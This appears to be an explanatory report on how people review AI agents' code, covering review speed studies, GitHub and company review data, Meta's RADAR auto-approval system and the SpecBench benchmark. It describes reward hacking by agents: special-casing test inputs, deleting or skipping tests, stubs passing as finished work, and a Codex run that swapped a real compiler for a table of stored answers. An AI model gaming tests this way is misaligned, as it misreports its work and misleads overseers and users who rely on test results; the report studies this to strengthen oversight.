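# Human oversight of AI-written software projects and the detection of reward hacking

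## What code reviewers check, and how code can pass tests without doing its job

Human oversight of AI-written software means people checking whether a program written by an AI agent does what they asked for. An agent is an AI model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human input. Programmers have long checked one another's work by running tests on it and reading it. Both methods work less well with agents, because agents produce code faster than anyone can read it and work towards passing the tests, so their code can pass without doing its job. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the check that stands in for a goal without meeting the goal. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, argue that once a project is too large for people to read, oversight "collapses onto a single surface: the automated test suite".

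### Tests, diffs and reviews

A program is text, and programmers measure its length in lines. A test is a second, much smaller program that runs the main one on a chosen input and compares the result with an answer fixed in advance. For a calculator, one test might enter 2 + 2 and check that the result is 4. A test suite is a program's full set of tests. If every test passes, the program gave the expected answers on those inputs, but it may still fail on others, and the expected answers may themselves be wrong.

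Teams keep a project's code in a shared repository. To change the code, a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can look at before it becomes part of the project. Reviewers see a diff, which shows exactly which lines the change adds and removes. It leaves out most of the surrounding code, though, and the meaning of the new lines may depend on that code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a 2018 study of three projects in which reviewers repeatedly needed to know about the context that a change was meant to fit into.

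Submitting a change usually triggers automatic tests. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google's system checks code style and runs the related test suites, and how developers must explicitly override any failure to go ahead. Reviewers therefore don't have to rely on the author's word that the tests ran on the version under review, but running tests automatically doesn't expand what they cover.

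In code review, another person reads the diff, comments on particular lines, asks for changes and eventually approves. At Google the reviewer marks the change "LGTM", for "looks good to me". This mostly means something weaker than "I checked that this works", which is how an outsider would probably read it. The early Google employee who introduced code review there told Sadowski and colleagues that its main purpose was to make people write code that other developers could understand; catching bugs was welcome but secondary. When the researchers asked engineers about a change that had just been reviewed, only two of the 44 who replied said that the comments had found a bug. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites a figure of 75% for the share of review findings that don't concern functional defects, the kind tests look for.

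Automated tools also comment on pull requests, so a long discussion doesn't prove that a person reviewed the code carefully. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that these comments inflate the apparent review effort unless they are separated from human ones.

### Passing the tests without doing the job

Suppose someone asks for a function (a small reusable piece of program) that puts a list of numbers in ascending order, and supplies three tests. The list 3, 1, 2 must come out as 1, 2, 3. The list 5, 4 must come out as 4, 5. The list 2, 8, 9 is already in order and must come out unchanged. Here are two solutions in the programming language Python:

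```python
def sort_numbers(numbers):
    remaining = list(numbers)
    result = []
    while remaining:
        smallest = min(remaining)
        remaining.remove(smallest)
        result.append(smallest)
    return result

def sort_for_tests(numbers):
    if numbers == [3, 1, 2]:
        return [1, 2, 3]
    if numbers == [5, 4]:
        return [4, 5]
    return numbers
```

`sort_numbers` picks out the smallest remaining number until none are left, which works for any list. `sort_for_tests` contains ready-made answers for two lists and returns any other list unchanged. Both pass all three tests, but given 9, 7, 8, `sort_numbers` returns 7, 8, 9, while `sort_for_tests` returns 9, 7, 8.

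This trick is called special-casing. The code recognises the tests' inputs and returns the expected answers instead of computing them. A fourth test that the author had never seen would expose it, and Zhao and colleagues build a formal measure of reward hacking on that idea. A glance at the code would also expose it in a six-line program, but may not in a longer one.

Hard-coded answers like these can run to thousands of lines. One agent in the SpecBench experiments had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. It delivered a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the test programs.

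An agent can also make a failing test suite pass without fixing the program. It can delete the failing test, mark it to be skipped, or change the expected answer to match the program's output. Anyone who reads the test files in the diff can see these changes, but Bacchelli (2022) reports that developers consider test code less important than production code. Machine-made changes may be an exception, since in an earlier eye-tracking experiment by Bertram and colleagues, reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when a patch was labelled as machine-generated. A changed test can also be legitimate, because requirements change and tests contain mistakes.

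Stubs are harder to see. A stub is a placeholder function with the right name and inputs, but its body does nothing or returns a fixed value. Programmers use stubs openly while they build the rest of a program, but a stub is a problem when it passes for finished work. For example, the name, description and place in the program of a password check can all look right even if it always returns "valid". It will pass any test that logs in with the correct password and fail only when a test tries a wrong one.

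Finally, some features work only in isolation. Zhao and colleagues describe agents that built a database with plausible code for each feature but no shared machinery underneath. Filtering, grouping and joining tables each worked when tested separately, but a query that joined two tables and then grouped the result failed because the grouping code could not find the columns that the join had introduced.

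A sorting function that loses one of two equal numbers has an ordinary bug. Whoever wrote it was trying to sort, and nothing in it refers to the tests. `sort_for_tests`, however, makes sense only as a way to pass the tests. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a piece of code would have any reason to exist if the tests had used different inputs.

The rule works for the compiler made of stored outputs but is less reliable in other cases. Honest programs also contain tables of fixed answers, such as tax rates or the lengths of months, and handle common inputs separately to save time. The database is harder to judge. Zhao and colleagues say that the agent was not deliberately cheating there, and that the failure came from working on one feature-level check at a time. They still count it as reward hacking because their measure is based on results, regardless of motive. By their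 classification, deliberate exploits are rare, and failures to make features work together are much more common. Someone who uses the term only for deliberate cheating will therefore find far less reward hacking in the same code.

Whether a failure is an honest bug or a deliberate shortcut matters to whoever has to decide what to trust next, though it may hardly matter to the user, who gets wrong output either way. After an honest bug, the other passing tests are about as trustworthy as before, but after a deliberate shortcut each of them needs a second look, because the same agent was trying to pass those tests too.

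### How fast people can read code

Research on how much code a person can usefully read goes back to 1976, when Fagan, at IBM, set out a formal inspection procedure in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. A team of four (a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester) studied the code individually, then met while one of them paraphrased it aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. Fagan's rates for operating-system code were 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. He limited sessions to two hours each and two a day because teams found fewer errors after that.

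Inspections of business software went faster. At the insurer Aetna, code inspection meetings covered 539 lines an hour on a program of 4,439 statements. The design and code inspections together caught 82% of all the errors found by the end of six months of actual use. That is a very good result, but it comes from one small program, Fagan was promoting the method, and the total leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Fagan also warned against treating the IBM figures as representative.

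The numbers programmers quote today come mostly from a study at Cisco Systems that ended in 2006. Smart Bear, which sells a review tool, collected data on 2,500 reviews by 50 developers over ten months. Its account on CM Crossroads recommends reading no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after about an hour. It suggests that a reviewer who exceeds 1,000 lines an hour is probably not looking at the code at all. A chart caption in Smart Bear's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* goes further, stating that the density of defects found is "almost zero after 400" lines.

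That last claim is questionable. Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* examines the full chapter behind these summaries. Because the defect records were unreliable, the analysts relied on the discussions in 300 of the reviews. Reviewers had found no defects in 61% of them. Reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. Yet reviewers found roughly 15 defects an hour whatever the size of the review, so much of the lower rate per line comes from dividing a similar number of defects by more lines. Fifteen defects an hour is 50 per thousand lines for someone reading 300 lines an hour, and 15 per thousand for someone reading 1,000. The data fit the idea that finding defects takes time at least as well as they fit a sudden drop in effectiveness at 400 lines. Reviewers may also have sped up where the code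 was easy and had few defects, and the study had no control group that could rule this out.

A better-controlled study, Kemerer and Paulk's *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009), supports the same conclusion. It analysed sets of 371 and 246 programs whose developers had reviewed their own work. Reading speed still made a difference after the study accounted for the developers' ability, and reviews at 200 lines an hour or less found a little over half of the defects in the code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the same rate as a ceiling.

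The size of a change matters separately from speed. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* cites a 2019 study by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli in which reviewers performed significantly better on small changes than on long and complex ones. The order in which reviewers read files may be part of the reason. Bacchelli reports that in more than half of reviews the reviewer began with whichever file the tool displayed first, and *Does Order Matter?* describes attention declining towards the later parts of a change. Reviewers are therefore more likely to miss a shortcut in the fortieth file than in the first.

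Google tries to keep code changes small. Sadowski and colleagues analysed the logs of about 9 million reviewed changes from January 2014 to July 2016, alongside 12 interviews and the survey. The median change altered 24 lines, and more than a tenth altered a single line. Most changes had one reviewer. Larger changes drew more comments, up to an average of 12.5 on changes of about 1,250 lines, or one comment per hundred lines. The logs don't record what reviewers missed, so they cannot show whether keeping changes small made the reviews better.

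### What carries over to code written by agents

All of these studies concern code that people wrote, but the limits on reading speed probably apply to AI-written code too, because they depend on the reader. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labelling code as AI-generated changes how people read it. In the experiment, 32 practitioners reviewed four short Python files, about 77 lines each, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all of the code, but some passages carried a notice that a fictional AI tool had generated them. Participants spent longer looking at the labelled passages, up to 60% longer for more complex code. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a sign of how closely someone reads, did not change. The experiment did not measure whether the extra time helped participants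 find the faults planted in the files, so it provides no evidence that suspicion makes reviewers better at finding them.

Figures for how many defects a review catches are less applicable to reward hacking. Fagan held that people have to be taught what to look for, and gave inspectors checklists based on errors found in earlier inspections. Inspectors checked, for example, whether the program tests the correct condition and passes on every value the next part needs. These checks suit code whose author was trying to solve the problem, and none of them covers whether the code recognises its own tests. An 82% detection rate for programmers' slips at an insurance company in 1975 therefore can't be used to estimate how often reviewers would catch a stored table of answers.

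In about 15% of the reviews in the Cisco study, authors had added explanatory notes beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. Smart Bear concluded that writing the notes had led authors to fix their own mistakes. Conley thought it more likely that a confident explanation leads reviewers to follow the author's reasoning instead of examining the code independently. Conley wanted to see how often reviewers found defects in the annotated lines, but the chapter does not report this. It would be useful to know who was right, because an agent can write fluent notes for every change it submits.

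### The time it takes to read a whole project

A rough estimate can assume a reviewing pace of 400 lines an hour, which is near the top of the range Smart Bear recommends and more than twice the pace of Fagan's meetings on operating-system code. Sadowski and colleagues found that the median Google developer spent 2.6 hours a week on reviews, which gives an idea of how long the work would take one person with other duties.

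| Lines of code | Hours at 400 lines an hour | Hours at 200 lines an hour | Weeks for one reviewer at 400 lines an hour, 2.6 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | about 4 | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 250 | 500 | 96 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 962 |

The bottom right figure is more than 18 years. Google's developers seem typical in how little time they spend on review. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) reports a survey of research software engineers in which 84% spent five hours a week or less on it. If a team assigned people to review full time, one person would need about 62 forty-hour weeks for a million lines, assuming they could keep up the pace all day, which both Fagan and Smart Bear advise against. Fagan's own procedure, with four people preparing and meeting at the operating-system rates, would take nearly 5,900 person-hours for 100,000 lines, not including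 the time to fix defects.

These hours cover only one reading of code that doesn't change. When the agent revises a file, somebody has to read the changes, and perhaps the code that depends on them. A team without enough time will read only some of the code, and can easily miss a shortcut in a single file.

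## Agents' pull requests on GitHub and in companies: how much people review

Most open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website that stores each pull request with its comments and approvals. Researchers have used these records, and the private records of a few companies, to measure whether anyone reviewed agents' changes, how many comments reviewers wrote and how long they took. None of the studies measured how often reviewers detect reward hacking. A team could comment on every change and still miss a stored table of answers, and unreviewed code may contain no reward hacking.

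### The public record

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests to popular GitHub projects (those with at least 100 "stars" from users). The record shows no review for 61% of them, and only agents reviewed another 23%. People visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. Agents wrote 72% of the 39,122 review comments.

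Some of the human comments weren't reviews either. The researchers sorted them with text-matching rules, which agreed with manual labels for 96.5% of a sample of 800. Instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, made up 28% of the human comments, and commands to testing and build systems made up 7%. The other 7,175 comments, about one for every five pull requests, include real criticism of the code but also "thanks" and "lgtm", because the researchers could not reliably separate the two.

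Someone may have read a pull request even if GitHub shows no review. A maintainer (someone who decides what goes into a project) can read a change carefully and merge it without writing anything. The person who started the agent may also have read the code before opening the pull request. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Most of this oversight leaves no trace on GitHub. Duma and colleagues couldn't tell whether someone had read a change without commenting or nobody had read it, so they counted both cases as unreviewed. The record can also overstate review, because a reviewer can approve a change without reading it.

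The 61% figure also depends heavily on which projects the researchers included. When they compared only repositories for which they had pull requests by both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the people's. People visibly took part in 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's.

However, 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with less than 2% of their comments on pull requests by people. Among pull requests that were reviewed, people alone reviewed 8% of those from agents and 25% of those from people. The comparison did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of work that people give to agents.

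### Whether people check agents' code more or less than before

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* includes a study of merged pull requests over time, which found that more than half of the agents' pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for people's own code, which stayed at about 14%. Projects that had at first merged agents' work unchecked seem to have begun treating it like anyone else's. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 61% above, because the samples differ and this one leaves out unmerged pull requests.

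The comparison between agents and people also depends on whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as a reviewer. For 40% of the agents' pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the code. The equivalent figure for human-written pull requests was about 22%. Agents' code has a higher rate of independent review than human code if the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and a lower rate if the developer counts as the author. Either choice is defensible, because developers know what they asked for and can readily notice code that doesn't do it, but they may also be impatient to finish.

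*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 repeat reviewers across 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As these people gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines. Approval rates for human-written code fell over the same period in the same repositories, so a general loosening of standards doesn't explain the change. The median size of agents' pull requests stayed flat, which makes it less likely that the work had become easier to approve.

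The paper interprets this as habituation, with reviewers approving out of habit as their workload grows. Reviewers may also have learned which changes they could trust, or how to get better code out of the agents. Approval rates aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, because they don't show whether reviewers missed more faults.

A project can have someone review nearly every change while the reviews become more superficial. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source repositories for AI research. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI use, and this rate hardly changed from early 2024 onwards. However, review comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half, for pull requests both with and without traces of AI use.

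In the same repositories, the review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower than for other pull requests. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. The rate was lowest for the contributors with the most automated activity, whom the paper calls "fleet operators". In some periods, other people reviewed fewer than 30% of the fleet operators' pull requests. That rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so the later fall explains only part of the difference. The study could identify AI use only where it left a trace, which it did in 17% of pull requests by the end, and some of the code in the comparison group was probably also written by AI.

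### Whether tests cover the code that agents add

When nobody reads a change, the project depends on its tests. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, measured how much of agents' new code the tests run. They took merged Java and Python pull requests, ran each project's full test suite, and recorded which added lines it executed. If an agent had also changed the tests, they reran the suite without those changes to separate the effect of the project's existing tests from that of the agent's own.

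Existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 65% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the new lines. The Python pull requests more often added features, which probably explains part of the difference, because existing tests can't call functions that didn't exist when the tests were written.

Agents could make up for this by writing tests for their own code, but 50.4% of the pull requests that changed program code included no test changes. Among those that did, average coverage rose from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python, but most of these pull requests did not improve coverage at all. In Python, only 22.5% did, and three quarters of the others contained new tests that ran code other than the lines the agent had added.

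In Java, many of the pull requests that did not increase test coverage already had full coverage. In the rest of them, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. The study did not establish whether agents deleted tests to make failing suites pass, and an agent that removes a feature normally has to remove its tests too.

Error handling had the worst test coverage in both languages. The tests missed 81% of the error-handling lines in Python and 86% in Java, although the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. A stub like the earlier password check could easily go unnoticed in such code.

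Coverage is also an upper limit on what tests check, because a test can run a line without checking that its result is right. Code written just to pass the tests will have high coverage. For example, the three tests in the previous section run every line of `sort_for_tests`, so its coverage would be 100%. The coverage figures come only from projects the researchers managed to build and measure, which were 10 of 14 in Java and 34 of 55 in Python.

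### Larger and more frequent changes at Meta

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the number of significant lines in each change merged by a person rose by 105.9% in a year. The number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and they attribute more than 80% of that increase to agents. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer was producing about 3.1 times as many lines as a year earlier. Reviewers dealt with a smaller share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

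These figures describe one company's growth, with no comparison to teams that didn't use agents. Lines of code are also an imperfect measure of reviewers' work, since renaming something throughout a project can change thousands of lines that need little thought. The trend doesn't seem unique to Meta. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that the median pull request grew by 64% in data from DX, the newsletter's publisher. DX sells software for measuring developers' productivity, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

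### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed company study. It uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at an unnamed software business with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

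The company roughly reached its target after ten months, and review changed a great deal along the way:

| Measure | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
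| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of people reviewing them by a factor of 1.5, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The percentages imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by roughly two thirds, while the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Most of the extra reviewing consisted of approvals without a comment, which roughly doubled.

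Review became thinner because there was more to review overall. Reviewers seem to have given AI-written code at least as much attention as other code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, those that the company had labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to have a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge.

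The researchers estimated AI's effect on productivity by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. The review figures in the table are weaker evidence because they are company-wide trends without a comparison group, and other changes at the company may have contributed to them. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending, so its experience may not be typical.

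Thinner review may let more faults through. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, but that isn't strong evidence, because the share can fall simply when the total grows quickly. So the researchers also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within seven days of merging a pull request with the AI label than after merging one without it. The overall rate was 45.5%.

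People who merge many AI-written changes are busy and open more pull requests of every kind, which could explain the increase in fixes even if the code is no worse. To allow for this, the researchers ran the same comparison on pull requests that added new features, as a placebo. Faults in earlier code shouldn't cause anyone to add features, so any increase in features must come from something else, such as a busy week. Features were more likely too, by 4.8 percentage points. The researchers estimated that the increase in fixes exceeded the increase in features by 0.3 percentage points after seven days and 0.6 after fourteen, and neither differs clearly from zero.

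The comparison gives some reassurance about faults that show up quickly, but it is coarse. It counts only fixes by the original author, can't link a fix to the files that needed it, and relies on titles to tell fixes from features. A third of pull requests had titles that fit no category. The comparison also can't detect reward hacking that nobody has noticed, so its null result doesn't indicate how many hidden shortcuts there are. Developers open a bug fix after discovering a fault, and a special-cased function that passes its tests gives them no reason to look for one.

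### Why large changes are harder to review

The simplest problem is the amount of reading. If each reviewer at that company handled twice as many pull requests, and the median one grew from 35 lines to 61, reading them all at the same speed would take about 3.5 times as long. Nothing in the earlier studies of reading speed suggests that people can read that much faster without missing more.

Reviewers at a large multinational software company describe the same strain. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers there, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then analysed survey answers from 2,590 people at the company. Of the respondents, 47% said that the pull requests they reviewed were too large at least half the time. This happened more often than before AI-assisted coding according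 to 60%, and less often according to 13%. Making the same comparison, 47% said that they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 19% said that they did so less often.

These are people's recollections, from one company, and only 9% of those invited gave usable answers. People who were annoyed about code review may have been keener to respond. The survey results were mixed, though. Respondents were evenly split on whether pull requests now more often lacked evidence of adequate testing, and those who said authors now ignored their comments less often outnumbered those who said more often. The interviewees were more negative about ignored comments, perhaps because they reviewed more.

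A reviewer's job also becomes harder when the author hasn't read the code. Someone who writes a function by hand has to think about it at least once, and the reviewer provides a second opinion. When a developer submits an agent's function unread, the reviewer is the first person to look at it and has nobody to ask about the reasons for it. In the survey, 49% said authors were unable to explain or justify a change more often than before, and 26% said less often. One interviewee described asking authors why they had done something and hearing, "AI just did this and I left it like that."

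Several reviewers told Newman and colleagues that they used to decide how closely to read a pull request partly by the author's experience and past work. This background no longer helps if they can't tell how much of the code the author wrote or checked. One said that every pull request now needs "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code".

A good description and a passing test suite don't remove the need for human review, because the agent can produce both. Yet Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some developers who had difficulty reviewing agents' code treated test results as guarantees that it was correct. Relying on good tests is a reasonable way to save time when checking for ordinary bugs, but it offers little protection against reward hacking.

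Review is also difficult because it requires understanding code outside the change. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* analysed 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named something elsewhere in the repository, such as an existing function that the agent could have used. The true share is probably higher, since the paper's automatic method misses many such references. The odds of such a comment rose by about 35% for every tenfold increase in the number of code files. The paper found a similar pattern in reviews of people's code, so the need for wider knowledge isn't specific to agents.

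People get much of that knowledge by reading one another's changes, so if they read less, they may gradually become worse at judging the changes they do read. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product", and gave this as a reason for not handing it over to an agent entirely. Another recalled an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after merging it. A reviewer who knew the surrounding code well might have spotted the problem before the merge, but someone looking only at the diff could easily approve the fix.

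Houck similarly argues that code review has always been a way to share knowledge and teach junior engineers, so judging it by the defects it finds leaves out much of its value. The survey supports this only in part. Most respondents (62%) agreed that reviewing had become less of an opportunity to mentor people, and 19% disagreed. But 43% agreed that review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase and 38% disagreed, which is not a statistically significant difference. Loss of understanding is a plausible long-term harm, and some developers say they already notice it, but none of these studies tested whether reviewers' understanding of their projects had changed.

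### Choosing what to read by risk

Low review coverage matters less if the unread changes are the safe ones. Correcting a spelling mistake in a help page doesn't need as much attention as changing the payment system. Of the reviewers Newman and colleagues asked, 57% said they had become more selective about what they read within a pull request, and 36% said they now assessed risk to decide how much attention to give each one.

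Meta has turned the idea into an automatic system called RADAR, which Adams and colleagues describe. RADAR first excludes certain kinds of change, including any that affect open-source code or code subject to financial-reporting rules. A statistical model then estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause trouble, chiefly an incident in Meta's live services. By default, a change written by a person must be among the safest 5% to continue. Most AI-written changes must be among the safest 20%, and changes from automated tasks with a good record among the safest 50%. Finally, a language model reads the code. RADAR can approve the change without a person only if the model finds no sign of risk and gives a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Code from bots also merges only after a delay, during which someone can still object.

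Meta's engineers bar automated tasks with words such as "test" in their names. This exclusion is especially relevant to reward hacking because it is meant to stop agents from altering the testing system without human oversight. The language model, however, treats added tests as a sign that a change is safe.

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed about 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000. RADAR-reviewed changes were a third as likely as other changes to be undone later, and a fiftieth as likely to cause incidents. Meta can therefore identify a large group of changes that rarely cause visible trouble. But these figures don't show that automated review is better than human review, because RADAR selects changes for being safe, and those changes would have had a better record whoever reviewed them. A fair test would randomly assign changes of equal risk to people or to RADAR.

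A change can also contain a shortcut without being likely to cause an incident. For example, a stub in a rarely used feature may never disrupt a live service, so a model that predicts incidents would probably not flag it. A team worried about reward hacking would also want reviewers to look at other changes, such as edits to tests or new features whose code seems too short for what it is supposed to do.

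Outside companies, reviewers seem to decide partly based on whether someone takes responsibility for the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Most did not reject AI-written pull requests on principle. They were more willing to spend time on a pull request that had a limited scope, explained its reasons, offered evidence beyond the automated tests, and came from someone who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. The paper also cites a study by Hora and Robbes, which found that 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories had a policy on AI contributions. About three quarters of those policies required human involvement.

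### AI review and other ways to reduce the load

Companies often respond to a backlog by adding AI reviewers. At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, 82% of respondents had used AI to review code. Of these, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than people who hadn't used it. Overloaded reviewers may be more likely to turn to AI, so this doesn't mean that AI review creates work, but it evidently hasn't removed the backlog. After relying on AI, 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

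The survey asked which other practices people had used or seen, and which two had helped most:

| Practice | Had used it or seen it used | Placed it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting authors to review their own pull request before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Telling reviewers what the author intended and why | 36% | 26% |
| Writing down unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% |
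| Encouragement or incentives for review from management | 27% | 16% |
| Requiring a pull request to be ready, for example with a passing build, before review | 41% | 15% |
| Blocking pull requests above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| Training, or sessions for sharing knowledge and tools | 12% | 10% |

The ranking favours common practices, since people are unlikely to choose something they have never seen. Training looks much better after accounting for this, because nearly as many people put it in their top two as had seen it. The ratings are opinions, and the study did not measure whether any of these practices led reviewers to find more faults.

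Self-review is the most promising practice for the problems described here because it gets authors reading the code again. But the table combines teams that expect authors to read their own changes with teams that let them run an AI reviewer first. An AI reviewer can remove routine mistakes before a colleague sees them, but the colleague is still the first human to read the code.

Explanations of intent help reviewers spot a function that does less than it should by giving them a description to compare with the code. But they may also discourage independent reading, as Conley suspected of the authors' notes in the Cisco study. If the agent writes the explanation, it may describe what the code is supposed to do without revealing that part of it is missing. The person who requested the work would avoid that problem by writing a short statement of intent before the agent starts.

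## SpecBench: software that passes its tests and fails in use

SpecBench, which Zhao and colleagues released in May 2026, measures how misleading it can be to judge an agent's code by its tests. Agents write 30 programs, including a spreadsheet, a Game Boy emulator and a C compiler, from little more than a description of each. The finished versions supplied with the benchmark range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for JSON, a common text format for data, to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel.

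### Two sets of tests for one program

An agent starts with a written specification, stubs to fill in and visible tests, which it runs repeatedly while it works. The researchers then score the result on held-out tests, which the agent never sees.

Each visible test covers one feature, while the held-out tests combine several. One project is the database from the first section, which answers queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. A single held-out query might join a table of employees to a table of departments, group the employees by department and keep only some of the groups. The specification states that people will combine features in this way. The supplied finished version passes both sets of tests, so passing them all is possible.

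Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the difference between the two pass rates:

*gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate*

Three of the programs that agents wrote show how it works:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| C compiler that really compiles | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
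| C compiler made of stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

The database failed about two thirds of the held-out tests, but anyone who saw only its visible test results would think it was finished.

Some of these percentages are based on very few tests, so figures for a single project can be very imprecise. The compiler project has 299 held-out tests, but the operating system kernel has 38, the ray tracer has 23, and the SQL database has only 11, so each SQL test is worth about 9 percentage points. (Four passes out of 11 would be 36%, so the published 35% can't be an exact count from one run.) The overall patterns are more reliable, since the whole benchmark has nearly 2,800 held-out tests and the researchers made about 2,000 runs.

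### The compiler made of stored answers

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the compiler in the last row under the direction of a search program called AIDE. AIDE keeps a tree of versions of the software. At each step it picks a promising version, has the agent fix or improve it, and scores the result on the visible tests.

Early in this run, Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines (middle row). It was far from finished, but it passed 43% of the held-out tests.

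Codex then tried something else. GCC, an established C compiler, was installed on the same machine, and Codex used it to compile and run the visible test programs and recorded what each one printed. It computed a hash of each test program's text, which is a short fingerprint that two different texts almost never share. It stored the fingerprints and the matching outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Reduced to its logic, the new "compiler" did this:

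```python
def compile_program(source):
    answer = stored_answers[fingerprint(source)]
    return program_that_prints(answer)
```

It contained nothing that could translate C. If someone had added a comment to one of the test programs, the fingerprint would have changed and the lookup would have failed. But the visible tests always used the same text, so it passed 97% of them. AIDE chose it over the real compiler because its score was higher.

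Three of the paper's four authors also helped write AIDE, so they are reporting a failure of their own tool. The failure doesn't depend on AIDE's details, though. Any process that generates many versions and keeps the one with the best visible score will select a complete table of answers over an incomplete compiler, and the person who receives the table may never learn that the compiler existed.

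This shortcut would have been easy to spot by reading the code. A programmer who opened the file expecting a compiler would probably see within a minute that it wasn't one, although reading all 2,900 lines would take more than seven hours at 400 lines an hour. The SQL database would be much harder to judge because each part of it looks like normal database code.

### Larger projects have larger gaps

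Zhao and colleagues compared the gaps with the length of each project's finished version. They found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points (28 in the paper's abstract) for every tenfold increase in length. At that rate, it would be about 50 points higher for the operating system kernel than for the JSON parser. The worst gap among projects under 10,000 lines was 21 points. Among those over 25,000, it was 100 points, which means that a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out test.

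Length is a poor predictor for any particular project, however. The fit has an R² of 0.21, so length accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some long ones divide into independent parts.

The trend may also have less to do with length than with how thinly the visible tests cover the larger projects:

| Length of finished version | Projects | Average lines | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
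|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | about 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | about 209 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | about 844 |

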